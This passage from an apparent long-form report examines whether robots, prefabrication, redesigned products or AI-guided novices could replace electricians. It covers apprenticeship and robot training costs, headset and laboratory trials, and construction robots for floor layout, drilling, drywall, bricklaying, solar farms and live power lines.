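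The training cost stays small under less favourable assumptions. Charging 5% interest on the money raises it from $1.85 to $3.61 an hour. If one apprentice drops out for each who finishes, and each dropout costs the employer $25,000, that adds about 46 cents. The $1.85 is only 4% of a loaded labour cost of about $45 an hour, which is far too little to make a contractor want a robot.

The years spent waiting for apprentices to qualify cost more than the training itself. If a contractor wins a large project in late 2026 and takes on more apprentices, they will not qualify until about 2031. Until then, the contractor has to compete for existing electricians. If that raises their loaded cost by 10%, the contractor pays an extra $4.50 an hour, more than twice the training cost, for every electrician on the job. A client whose factory opens late may lose even more.

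Contractors also have to guess how much work they will have in five years, and demand in the industry fluctuates. Taking on too many apprentices is expensive, so many firms wait, which makes the next shortage worse. In the British survey, 39% of employers, mostly small firms, planned to recruit fewer apprentices.

### What a robot skill costs

To teach a robot a skill, a company has to record demonstrations, train a model on them and test the result. *GEN-1* reports that the start-up Generalist AI trained its model on more than half a million hours of recordings of people handling objects. About 60 apprentices work that many hours during their training. None of the recordings came from robots, and the company then needed only about one hour of robot data for each new task.

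Published costs for such data are rough. The blog Live in the Future estimated $17 to $24 for each hour of robot operation at a training facility run by the humanoid robot maker Apptronik. That looks too low, because it assumes about 75 staff and at least 1,800 robot-hours a day, so each person would have to steer three or more robots at once. *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, by Robotics Center, a company in the business, puts operators' wages at $20 to $35 an hour in cheaper American cities and adds 30% to 40% for benefits and taxes. That brings the cost of one person's time to $26 to $49 an hour, before equipment.

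Even at $50 an hour, half a million hours of recordings would cost $25 million. Engineers, computing, hardware and failed attempts could easily cost more than that, and companies rarely publish those figures.

If developing a robot's electrical skills costs an illustrative $500 million, and the maker has to recover that over five years, it must recover $100 million a year, however many robots there are. In the table, each robot is assumed to work 2,000 hours a year.

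| Robots in use | Skill cost per robot per year | Per human-equivalent hour at full speed | At quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $5 | $20 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $0.50 | $2 |

With 1,000 robots, the skill alone costs more per hour than an electrician. It takes about 27,000 robots working at full speed to bring the skill's hourly cost down to $1.85, the same as the electrician's training. That is more than three times the number of full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, but only about 3% of the number of American electricians' jobs. The maker can recover its money without taking over most of the trade, but it needs a large fleet doing work that the skill covers.

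The maker could also spread the cost across other industries, because a model that has learned to handle objects in homes and warehouses needs less extra training for wiring. Generalist AI argues that this extra cost eventually almost disappears. In its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, a robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten new tasks after a single demonstration of each. Five minutes of data raised this to 83%. *Robots learn 1,000 tasks in one day from a single demo* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that an academic team taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each, in less than 24 hours of demonstration time.

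These tasks were short and simple, such as unzipping a pouch or placing an object, and an 83% success rate is far below what a contractor would accept. Generalist AI has acknowledged that some tasks need more than 99% success to be useful in real settings, according to The Robot Report.

Precision is expensive too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 models in simulation to see how many demonstrations a robot needs as the tolerance tightens. Their results fit the formula

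log *N* = *m* ÷ (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *N* is the number of demonstrations, *P* is the clearance in millimetres, and *m* and *n* are constants. The limit *c* is the finest precision the whole system can reach, and it depends on the robot's cameras and the quality of the demonstrations. As *P* approaches *c*, the number of demonstrations rises without bound. For a peg that has to go into a square hole 90% of the time, halving the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres multiplies the number of demonstrations by more than a hundred.

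The researchers extrapolated part of that curve, and it applies to robots that learn only by imitation. Adding a wrist camera or improving the demonstrations lowers *c*. Practising on the real robot, as Physical Intelligence's screwdriving robot did, can also get around the problem. Copying demonstrations alone looks like a poor way to learn to connect a terminal.

### Learning from videos of tradespeople

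If robots could learn from videos, companies could avoid much of this work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* says that apprentices often spend years watching and practising, while humanoids could analyse millions of construction videos. It also says that developers would need vast amounts of construction data, and that large-scale use of humanoids in construction may be a decade away.

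Robots can learn from recordings of people. *EgoScale* (2026) compared models trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. After further training on a robot, the models trained on more video did consistently better at tasks requiring dexterity. Ten electricians wearing head cameras would record 20,000 hours in a year of normal work. That would be much cheaper than collecting the data by steering a robot by hand.

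But most existing videos don't record what the hands feel. A viewer can see an electrician tighten a terminal but not how hard. *FACT* (2026) recorded people's touch and force along with video, and used all of this data to train a robot model. The robot performed noticeably worse when the force data was removed. With it, the model seemed to learn nearly as well from human demonstrations as from robot ones.

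Ordinary videos of tradespeople can therefore teach a robot what to do next and roughly how to move, but it has to learn the feel of the work from instrumented gloves or practice. A company could pay electricians to wear such gloves, but much of the trade's useful knowledge would still be hard to record, because the camera doesn't show why an electrician opened one box rather than another.

### What makes copying expensive

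Copying a trained model to another robot costs almost nothing, but the copy is only useful if it works there. The biggest obstacle is that sites vary. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that, on one robot body, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 27.3% with 5,000 hours and 44.1% with 30,000 hours. The curve showed no sign of flattening, but even with a hundred times more data, the robot still failed more than half the time.

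Differences between robots also make it harder to copy skills from one to another. Two machines may describe the same movement with different numbers, such as joint angles or hand positions. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), adding data from other robots may not help if these formats conflict. When engineers converted everything to a common format, the model's errors fell steadily as the data grew. *GE-Act 2.0* also found some transfer to a second robot body, which scored 20% and 16.7% on two skills with little more than an hour of its own data for each. Copying is cheapest between identical robots, and a maker that changes the hand or the cameras will probably have to pay for some retraining.

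The robot also has to be tested on each kind of job. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At ten minutes per socket, that takes 500 hours for one kind of socket in one kind of wall. A company could afford this for a standard fitting in new flats, but not for every combination of box, wire and wall in old houses. The tests may also have to be repeated after each major update to the model.

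A flaw in a copied skill may also appear in all 10,000 robots at once, whereas an electrician who makes poor joints endangers only their own customers. Regulators and insurers would therefore have good reason to demand more evidence from a robot maker than a licensing board asks of one person, and producing that evidence would add to the fixed cost.

### When scarcity protects electricians and when it pays for robots

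Long apprenticeships both protect qualified electricians and raise the reward for building a robot. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of work.

Electricians have the advantage in finding faults in old houses, because a robot maker would struggle to spread its development costs over enough similar jobs. A shortage of electricians for this work raises their pay for a long time before it leads to a machine that can do it. Some customers will delay repairs or go without, but they can't buy a substitute.

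Automating socket fitting in new blocks of flats is more likely to pay off, once robots can finish the task reliably. Suppose a shortage raises an electrician's loaded cost by $4.50 an hour. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year at full speed would save its owner an extra $9,000 a year, almost enough to cover its $10,000 share of the skill cost in a fleet of 10,000. In a fleet of 1,000, each robot's share is $100,000, so the extra saving makes little difference. A shortage of electricians speeds up automation mainly where robots are already close to competitive and the work recurs on many sites.

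The shortage also has to last long enough for the robot maker to recover its investment. Apprentices who start now will qualify around 2031 and could bring wages down before then. In April 2025, Google announced support for the union training system, which aims to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices and increase the supply by 70% within five years. If such programmes succeed, they will reduce both the profit from building robots and the pay of existing electricians.

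People who are already qualified are in a better position than those about to start. They can earn high wages while robot makers are still developing robots with the same skills, whereas someone who begins an apprenticeship today needs the trade to stay in demand for decades after 2031.

Automation could also make it harder to get an apprenticeship. British firms recover the cost of apprentices by charging customers for the apprentices' work, much of which is routine. If robots took over the repetitive wiring, a firm that now gains £97 on each apprentice over four years would lose money instead, unless customers paid more or the state covered the difference. Firms would then train fewer people, and electricians who can do the remaining work would become even scarcer.

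## Cutting trade labour without a robot electrician

A contractor who is short of electricians can move much of the wiring into a factory, buy products that take less skill to install, or use software to guide workers with less training. None of these requires a dexterous robot on site.

### Moving the work into a factory

Prefabrication means building assemblies away from the site so that less work is left to do there. For conduit, a shop cuts and bends each pipe to match the design, tags it with a number and ships the set to the site, where a crew joins the pieces (Chalhoub, Ayer and Ariaratnam, 2021, *Augmented Reality for Enabling Un- and Under-Trained Individuals*). A contractor can start with little more than workbenches and racks for spools of wire, or buy kits labelled by room or floor, according to Electrical Contractor's *Contractors Are Embracing Prefab as a Business Strategy*.

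Data centres suit prefabrication particularly well because they repeat the same equipment many times, the drawings are finished early, and the owners will pay for speed. The contractor Legence adds in *The Benefits of Prefabrication in Data Centers* (2025) that local skilled workers are in short supply. Aldridge, a family electrical contractor on one data-centre campus, says in ForConstructionPros's *New Grade Control Launched a Family Electrical Contractor* that prefabrication helps it keep winning work there. ABB, which sells prefabricated power systems, puts their gain in speed at 30%, or up to 50% if the design is also standard, in *The benefits of a modular approach*. These figures are for the schedule, not for labour. A factory can assemble the power equipment while crews are still pouring foundations, so a data centre can open sooner even if the work takes as many hours.

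On a laboratory project for the US Department of Energy, project leaders estimated that crews did nearly 70% of the labour on the building's rack systems off site, Construction Owners reported in *DOE Lab Project Highlights Growing Role of Prefabrication in High Tech Construction*. The estimate covers only the racks, so the share for the whole building was probably lower.

Moving work off site eliminates only some of the hours. In an invented example, a job takes 1,000 hours on site at $45 an hour. The contractor moves 700 of those hours to a shop, where better conditions cut them to 525 and less-skilled workers cost $30 an hour. Site hours fall by 70%, but total hours fall by only 17.5%, to 825. The labour bill falls by 35%, from $45,000 to $29,250. Half of that saving comes from fewer hours and half from the lower hourly cost in the shop. The example leaves out the cost of the shop and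 the lorries. The trade magazine EC&M recommends that contractors track the same two sources of savings in *Maximizing the Benefits of Prefabrication in Electrical Contracting*.

Prefabrication therefore splits electrical work between qualified electricians and shop workers with less skill and lower pay. EC&M says shops can pay "lesser-skilled employees" a lower rate for standardised work, and that having qualified electricians work on assemblies or paint boxes on site is a poor use of them. Qualified electricians keep the harder work and probably their hourly rate, but each building needs fewer of their hours. Prefabrication, like robots, may also take away some of the routine work that apprentices learn on.

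Contractors expect the shift to continue. The consulting firm FMI surveyed more than 250 contractors, who said they spent 18% of their craft labour hours on prefabrication and expected to spend 34% within five years, according to Building Design+Construction. If they are right and the volume of work stays the same, hours on site would fall by about a fifth. But the survey covered contractors in general, not only electrical ones, and they could easily be wrong about how fast they will modernise.

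Prefabrication needs only people, benches and good drawings at first, but it can make later automation easier. A robot that could not wire a socket on a building site might still assemble thousands of identical socket boxes at a bench, which would spread its integration cost over all of them.

Repair work in old buildings gains little from any of this. A shop can't cut a pipe to length until somebody has measured the space, and in an old house the cable routes are hidden and often undocumented. Sermarini, Michlowitz and colleagues describe retrofitting existing buildings as a challenge that still needs better tools. Even with perfect drawings, factory work could replace only the assembly. If an electrician spends two hours on a fault and only 15 minutes of that making new connections, moving those connections to a factory would save at most an eighth of the visit.

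### Changing the product

Some of the trade's handwork exists only because of how manufacturers design the parts. With a screw terminal, the installer has to judge how far to tighten the screw. A push-in connector grips the stripped wire with a spring, so the pressure doesn't depend on the installer. In plug-together wiring, the factory fits plugs to the cables and the installer clicks them together. With a wireless light switch, nobody has to run a cable down the wall from the light.

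The saving depends on how much of the job is connecting wires. Take the flat with 40 sockets from earlier, and assume that each socket has six wires and takes ten minutes to fit with screw terminals, including 30 seconds a wire. If push-in terminals take ten seconds a wire, they save two minutes a socket. Fitting all the sockets then takes 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 6 hours 40 minutes, a fifth less. The percentage saving for the whole flat would be smaller, because push-in terminals don't speed up drilling studs or pulling cable.

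Wireless switches can save more labour in an old house than in a new one. In a new building the walls are still open when the electrician runs the cable, whereas adding a wired switch to a finished room can mean cutting into plaster and repairing it afterwards. Product redesign can therefore reduce some of the work that prefabrication can't. The old cables stay in the walls, however, and someone still has to find the fault when one fails.

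Connections that are easier to make also help robots. The two-armed robot that plugged in a charger in all 30 attempts had a simple job because a manufacturer had designed a plug that fits only one way round and needs no tightening. If builders switched from screwed connections to plugs, a robot would need much less skill to do the same wiring.

Tools that make electricians faster could raise or lower their pay. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use an electric cable stripper as their example of a tool that makes workers faster at what they already do. Each electrician installs more cable, which makes installation cheaper. Electricians can earn more if customers respond by ordering a lot more, but their wages fall if the price falls faster than the amount of work grows.

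New products can also create skilled work. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that computer networks, fibre optics, and heating and lighting that respond to occupancy have greatly increased the amount and complexity of cabling in modern buildings. Planning and maintaining these systems takes expertise that electricians did not need before. Acemoglu and colleagues regard the creation of new expert tasks as the only kind of technological change that clearly benefits workers. The low-voltage lighting that Alter expects to reduce the need for electricians could therefore remove simple wiring work but add harder work on the controls.

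### Using AI to direct less-trained people

In the most radical proposal, people keep doing the handwork while AI supplies the knowledge. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025, the Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas said that AI was becoming very good at office work, but that opening a door was still hard for robots. If that gap persisted, people's most valuable contribution would be manual labour. Bricken imagined people wearing earphones and camera glasses while an AI told them what to do and drew a box around the object to pick up. He called them "human meat robots" and considered this a "really dystopian" future.

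Douglas thought this stage would last only about a decade. Like Physical Intelligence, he blamed robots' clumsiness mostly on a lack of data. He thought it would still be a terrible decade, because many people would lose their jobs before robots could produce the abundance that might compensate them.

The main objection is Polanyi's paradox, the idea that instructions can't pass on everything a tradesperson knows. An experienced electrician may notice a warm cover plate or a faint smell of burning without being told to look for it. Safety is an even harder problem, because a novice who touches the wrong conductor may be hurt before any software can react. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, says that help has to arrive before an error spreads and that the system should hand over to an expert when it is uncertain. The system also has to cope with weak networks and partial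 video, both of which are likely in a crawl space.

### Trials with headsets

Researchers have tested guiding tradespeople with augmented reality headsets, which overlay a 3D model on the wearer's view of the room. In an experiment by Chalhoub and Ayer, workers from an electrical company assembled prefabricated conduit 45% faster with a headset than with paper plans, and made 75% fewer mistakes. With paper plans, the less experienced workers did worse than their more experienced colleagues, but with the headset they outperformed them.

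Chalhoub and colleagues then asked whether people with no training could do the work too. Industry professionals, construction students and people with no construction experience all wore headsets. The students and the inexperienced participants assembled prefabricated conduit, then stuck notes on the walls to mark where electrical devices should go. Each professional did only one of the two tasks.

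| Group | Time to assemble conduit | Assembled correctly | Time to mark device positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry professionals | 285 seconds | 89% | 164 seconds |
| Construction students | 300 seconds | 61% | 114 seconds |
| No construction experience | 276 seconds | 71% | 103 seconds |

The untrained group assembled the conduit as fast as the professionals, and the differences in correctness were not statistically significant. But with only 18 to 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Six of the 21 untrained people made a mistake, compared with two of the 18 professionals. The untrained group marked positions faster but less accurately, by an average of 6.5 centimetres vertically and 3.5 centimetres horizontally. The researchers suspected that the untrained group didn't realise how much the later work depends on accurate marks.

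These tasks needed little manual skill. A shop had already cut and bent the conduit, the researchers had loaded an accurate 3D model, and everyone knew how to use a screwdriver. No untrained group worked from paper plans, so the experiment can't show how much the headset helped untrained people. It mostly tested whether people can follow a plan when they see it in place, and they largely could.

Two other studies suggest that headsets mainly help people understand drawings. In *Exploring the Impact of Augmented Reality on Work Performance*, Chaudhari, Goodrum and colleagues (2025) gave novices and industry workers a full-scale assembly task with mechanical, electrical and plumbing parts. Participants worked faster, with less rework and fewer errors, when they used a highly detailed model in the headset instead of paper, except that industry workers' error rate did not improve significantly.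 Some participants found the headset distracting. In *Impact of Spatial Cognitive Abilities on the Effectiveness of Augmented Reality*, Kwiatek (2018) tested pipe fitters and engineers with augmented reality software and found that people with weaker spatial skills benefited most.

The advantage may also fade quickly with practice. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 scrub nurses assembled instruments faster with a headset than with a paper manual. The less experienced nurses gained most, with the turning point after four to six previous uses. Error rates did not differ significantly. An electrician fitting 40 identical sockets in a flat would pass that point in the first morning, so guidance should help most with unfamiliar equipment.

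### A trial with 153 novices

Headsets display a plan that somebody has already made. The Anthropic researchers had in mind an AI that works out the steps itself, and there is little evidence on how well that works for manual work. Randomised trials of generative AI have tended to study people such as consultants, web developers and customer service agents, the examples given in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The closest large trial involving hands-on work took place in a biology laboratory.

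*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked through tasks such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to ask for.

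AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

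Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers think watching a demonstration may teach manual technique better than reading text. AI also gave wrong answers that novices were poorly equipped to catch, including incorrect DNA sequences and unsuitable materials. An electrician's apprentice who gets bad advice from a chatbot has the same problem and could also get a shock.

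The trial only partly supports the objection to AI-directed hands. So few people finished the core sequence that the researchers had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on unspoken technique, which suggests that novices can pick up some hand skills without a teacher. The models date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's. Participants typed questions and could upload photographs, though 40% of the AI group never did, whereas Bricken imagined an AI that watches continuously. A laboratory is also orderly, with the equipment laid out, while an old house is disorderly and has no inventory of what it contains, so the result may overstate or understate what guidance could do for wiring.

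### Guidance in the field

Companies already sell software that guides technicians. Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant, described by Acemoglu and colleagues, compares pictures and notes about faulty equipment with a large database of past problems and suggests what to do next. Engineers using it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time, but Acemoglu and colleagues give no figure for time spent on the repair itself.

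This kind of guidance depends on good records. *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions* (Williams, 2026) describes Campfire's system for converting manuals and design files into instructions for a phone or glasses, which experts still have to check. *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale* (Alagusundaram, 2026) argues that expanding such systems depends less on the headset than on recognising equipment and connecting to its data. Maintenance electricians in factories are likely to get useful guidance first, because a factory has manuals, sensor readings and many copies of the same machine. A house from the 1930s has none of these, although a phone camera and a remote expert might still help identify an odd fitting.

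Guidance can also slow down training. Contractor, a trade magazine, suggests that firms using AI should measure how long new technicians take to work competently without close supervision. If they take six months longer, the firm has traded the office hours it saved for repeat visits and extra work for senior staff. Christopher Stanton was more hopeful in a ServiceMag interview, *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades*. He hoped that short lessons just before a task would suit young technicians better than long programmes, but called this speculative.

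### What guided hands would earn

Patel disagreed with the Anthropic researchers about pay. He argued that if AI labour becomes enormously valuable but needs people to do physical work, those people's labour becomes more valuable too, so the average person's wages might rise.

Acemoglu and colleagues are more pessimistic about people who already have a trade. They imagine a tool that lets anyone with a screwdriver maintain aircraft. Mechanics would inspect and handle parts for the tool, and their pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because airlines would no longer need to pay for scarce knowledge. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both keep people from colliding, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, mainly because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within days.

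Both arguments can be true at the same time. Demand for physical work could raise wages for untrained workers while the extra pay for knowing a trade shrinks. A former office worker might gain from that, and a qualified electrician might lose. The size of each effect depends on how many people the guidance enables to do trade work, which could be many if AI has displaced a lot of office workers.

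Taxi driving is the nearest precedent. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60%, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both changes. Driverless taxis now threaten the newer drivers' jobs too.

Electricians have more protection than taxi drivers had when ride-hailing apps arrived, because most adults could already drive but few can wire a panel. Licensing rules would also limit what a novice guided by software could do alone. But an ordinary person can deal with most of the physical obstacles that defeat a robot in an old house, and customers pay electricians largely for knowing where to look and what is safe to touch. If software could reliably tell a novice both, fault-finding could remain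 human work for decades and still lose much of its pay premium.

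## Robots at work on building sites and power lines

Robots already mark floors, drill ceilings, finish walls and place solar panels on commercial projects. Nearly all of them do one step of a job and leave the rest to people. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small, adaptable machines that repeat a single task have had the most success for years, although this is starting to change as the technology improves.

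Most published output figures come from the machines' makers. A few come from contractors who paid for the work, and those deserve more weight.

### Marking out floors

Before building on a bare concrete floor, a crew has to mark where everything goes. Crews working by hand measure from the drawings, mark points and snap chalk lines between them. A floor-layout robot instead drives across the concrete and prints the plan on it at full size.

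The American company Dusty Robotics makes a floor layout robot called FieldPrinter. According to the company's *The Floor Layout Robot That Prints Your Model on the Slab*, it prints walls, door swings, anchor locations and the openings for pipes and cables, and has covered more than 300 million square feet in over 1,000 buildings. That is an average of around 300,000 square feet per building, which suggests that the typical customer has a very large project. Dusty Robotics' *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* gives its accuracy as a sixteenth of an inch and its speed as up to ten times that of tape and chalk. The company also claims that the robot avoids obstacles on cluttered floors unsupervised.

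These claims leave out the work of preparing the building's digital model. Designers and trades have to agree on the model before the robot arrives, because the robot can print only what is in it, and an error in the model ends up on the floor. The maker doesn't publish how many robots are in use or how many fewer people a layout crew needs with one. An electrician who arrives after the robot has finished measures less but still has to transfer the marks from the floor to the wall or ceiling and do the wiring.

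### Drilling ceilings

Electricians drill many overhead holes to hang conduit, cable trays and lights from ceilings. Jaibot, a mobile robot from the toolmaker Hilti, drills them from a digital plan. The best evidence about it comes from *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* (Clark, 2025), in which a contractor's director of field engineering describes the company's trial of the robot on a health-care headquarters project in Austin, Texas. One operator used the robot to lay out and drill 355 of the 378 overhead electrical holes on the lower level in 12 working hours.

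The contractor gained more from the timing than from the drilling speed. Because the robot works out positions from the plan rather than from marks on the floor, the crew could drill before pouring the ground-floor slab, which cut roughly two weeks from the schedule. Nobody had to work overhead on a ladder or lift. But the robot reaches only 16.5 feet, and the trades had to settle the anchor points earlier than usual. Clark says the trial used fewer people and fewer hours but doesn't say how many people would have drilled the same holes by hand.

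One floor of one building is a small sample. McKinsey lists ceiling-drilling robots among several kinds of site robot that companies have piloted but not yet deployed on a large scale.

### A working day with a drilling robot

At Clark's rate, the robot would drill about 237 holes in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. It spends only part of that time drilling. Before it can start, according to Hilti, somebody uploads the design, loads the job file onto a tablet, and sets up a total station, a surveying instrument that locates points precisely on site. The operator then has to move the robot between areas, deal with holes it can't drill, and clean up.

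Clark doesn't break down the 12 hours, so the division in this table is invented, apart from the total number of holes.

| Part of the day | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Loading the plan and setting up the surveying instrument | 45 |
| Drilling 237 holes at one minute each | 237 |
| Moving between positions | 100 |
| Exceptions, such as hitting steel or finding a duct in the way | 50 |
| Cleaning up and packing away | 48 |

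On these assumptions, a drill that worked twice as fast would save only about two of the eight hours. Better ways of moving and positioning the robot could save nearly as much. The operator is there all day, so the contractor saves labour only if drilling by hand would have taken more than one person or more than one day.

Exceptions take a disproportionate amount of time. The robot left 23 holes undrilled in Austin, about 6% of the total. If a person needed five minutes for each, including moving the ladder, drilling them would take almost two hours, or 14% of the robot's and person's combined time. Those holes are also likely to be awkward to drill.

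Other machines have the same gap between peak and average speed. Hadrian X, a bricklaying robot made by the Australian company FBR, laid up to 228 blocks in an hour on its first commercial building, but The Market Online gives its average as 174, about a quarter less.

### Drywall

Drywall finishers cover the joints between boards with compound, sand it smooth and prime the wall. The work is tiring and repetitive. The surface is large and flat, and a finisher can usually sand away a mistake and redo the spot. That makes finishing much easier to automate than wiring, where mistakes can stay hidden.

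Canvas, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2017, built one of the first robots for this work. Its 1200CX model sprays on all the compound in one step, which Canvas claims cuts the time for applying and sanding it from five days to two. Some of that saving is probably drying time between coats, so the hours of labour may have fallen by less. Walls & Ceilings reports spray rates of 2,000 square feet a day on recent projects. A worker still operates the machine, but it needs no drawings or scan of the room, according to Bluebeam's *No Plans?*.

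Canvas, which makes a drywall-finishing robot, had more trouble finding a business model than getting the robot to work. ENR's *JLG Acquire Canvas, Maker of Drywall-finishing Robotics Platform* reports that until the end of 2021, Canvas ran the robot with its own employees and often worked as the drywall subcontractor. That put it in competition with the firms most likely to buy its machine. It then started training contractors' workers to use the robot. The article quotes an executive at JLG, which makes lifting platforms, who liked the technology from the start but disagreed with Canvas's early strategy of acting as a contractor.

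JLG bought Canvas in January 2026 for an undisclosed sum and plans to combine Canvas's drywall robot with its own lifts. JLG was still only previewing the machine at a trade show that year, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Drywall robot and smart construction technology lead JLG's CONEXPO-CON/AGG exhibit*. The JLG executive imagines an operator on the ground controlling a swarm of robots that work at height. If that happens, one person would do the work of several, but the drywall robots have not yet been shown to make that possible.

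Origin, a newer company, makes a stronger claim: its OG-1 robot applies compound, sands and primes three times as fast as a human crew (Koetsier, 2026, *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans*). Origin's chief executive told Koetsier that the figure covers a full shift, including set-up, tool changes and maintenance, which makes it more useful than a peak rate. An existing crew member guides the robot and keeps it supplied. The robot reaches 14 feet and works near other trades without a cordon.

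The company also says that OG-1 can start work on an unfamiliar site without new training. If so, the robot's skills transfer to new places outside the laboratory. But no customer data supports the claim yet, and walls vary far less between buildings than wiring does. Origin has raised $20 million, partly to teach the robot other trades.

### Bricklaying

Hadrian X is a truck-mounted robot arm that lays large blocks from a digital wall design. It has drawn bold headlines for years. *24 heures pour construire une maison* (Filankembo, 2026) has a headline about building a house in 24 hours, and claims that the robot can do as much in an hour as a person does in a day. But laying the blocks is only one stage of building a house, and the roof, plumbing, wiring and finishes take much longer.

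The Market Online reports that a bricklaying robot's first commercial building, a one-and-a-half-storey community centre in Western Australia, took a week, including a weekend break. Five years later, Electronics360's *Bricklaying robot stacks 360 blocks an hour to speed up homebuilding* (2025) gave a rate of more than 285 blocks an hour in trials, well below the 360 in its headline.

FBR entered the United States with a demonstration project, shipping one new machine to Florida to build between five and ten single-storey houses with a partner, according to The Robot Report. It planned to sell finished walls as a service so that local contractors wouldn't have to buy the machine. Under that arrangement, FBR has to find enough work to keep a very large robot busy.

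The robot could also change electricians' work indirectly. According to The Robot Report, its blocks have hollow cores that line up when stacked, so cables can run through the wall. Electricians might then spend less time cutting channels for cables.

### Solar farms and earthworks

Solar farms suit robots much better than most buildings do. The ground is open, the rows are regular, and workers repeat the same few steps thousands of times. The projects are also large enough to spread the cost of moving a machine to the site.

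Solar crews install the piles that hold up the panels before the panels themselves. Built Robotics' RPD 35 is an ordinary excavator fitted with sensors, steel arms and baskets of piles, and it positions and drives the piles itself. The company told pv magazine (2023) that a two-person crew could install 300 piles a day, compared with about 100 for a conventional team. It also claimed the machine was up to five times faster, but its daily figures work out to about three times. The baskets hold close to 200 piles, so a crew has to refill them at least once to install 300.

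In September 2025, Blattner and Built Robotics (2025) announced that Blattner, a large builder of solar farms, would use dozens of Built Robotics' robots over three years, after trying them on five projects. Blattner's decision to continue is better evidence than the maker's speed claim. The robots will also survey, carry materials, drill and dig trenches. Trained operators manage them from a safe distance, and Built Robotics says its machines have injured nobody on dozens of projects.

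Mortenson, another builder of solar farms, uses GPS-guided equipment to drive piles. Cadalyst reports that the company needs fewer workers for this and moves the others to different tasks.

Crews at solar farms lift panels weighing 75 to 100 pounds each for eight to ten hours a day, often in desert heat. The US utility AES developed a robot called Maximo to lift and place them. An early version, described by The Robot Report, took the panel out of its box, set it on the support and made one of the attachments, while a tractor towed the platform along the row.

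In March 2026, Maximo finished placing 100 megawatts of panels at a solar farm in California, using up to four robots. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports the company's figures of 400 to 500 panels a shift and up to 24 panels per person per shift hour, nearly twice the usual rate in the region. If the first figure is for one robot over eight hours, each robot worked with two or three people. The earlier account in The Robot Report puts a manual crew at 250 to 300 panels a day, which would also take roughly three people at about half of Maximo's rate per person. The robot therefore seems to have raised the crew's output without making the crew much smaller.

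The company says its robots consistently place more than one panel a minute, which would be at least 480 in eight hours or 600 in ten. They actually place 400 to 500 a shift, which suggests they lose some time. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that skilled union technicians worked alongside the robots.

Progress was slower than AES had hoped. Its website showed nearly 10 megawatts installed by mid-2025, and AES hoped to use Maximo on up to 5,000 megawatts over the following three years. The 100 megawatts finished in March 2026 is 2% of that. AES advertised panels installed in half the time at half the cost, but in a separate case study it claims only a reduction of up to 50% in installation time on selected parts of the work. The case study lists light, dust, wind and temperature among the difficulties.

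All of this is mechanical work. People still have to connect the panels to each other and to the equipment that feeds the grid, which is the part closest to an electrician's trade.

*Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Bedrock's equipment was digging without an operator on infrastructure projects for two contractors, Sundt and Zachry. Bedrock fits its system to existing machines, so contractors can keep their own excavators. Nine months earlier, the company was still testing with human supervision. According to Bedrock Robotics, a manager at Sundt said then that the best operators found mass digging monotonous and could spend their time on more specialised work.

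This fits McKinsey's finding that pilots in groundworks and roadworks, such as driverless pavers and rollers, had been more successful than those inside buildings. It also fits the exposure ranking by Sartor and colleagues, in which pile-driver operators came first. A robot that controls one heavy machine can do most of its operator's work, whereas the drilling robot takes over only a few of an electrician's tasks.

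### Live power lines

Line workers often repair local power lines without switching them off, so that customers keep their electricity. This is called live-line work, and people who do it wear heavy insulating gear and work at height. Robots appeal to utilities mainly by keeping people away from the wires.

Utilities in several countries, including the United States and Japan, have used remotely controlled arms for power-line work, but the largest announced purchases are in China. State Grid, the country's main grid operator, was using a fourth-generation robot in Tianjin in 2020, according to CnTechPost's *China's State Grid puts fourth-generation robots to work* (2020). State Grid's robots included a two-armed autonomous model and a one-armed model that shared the work with a person.

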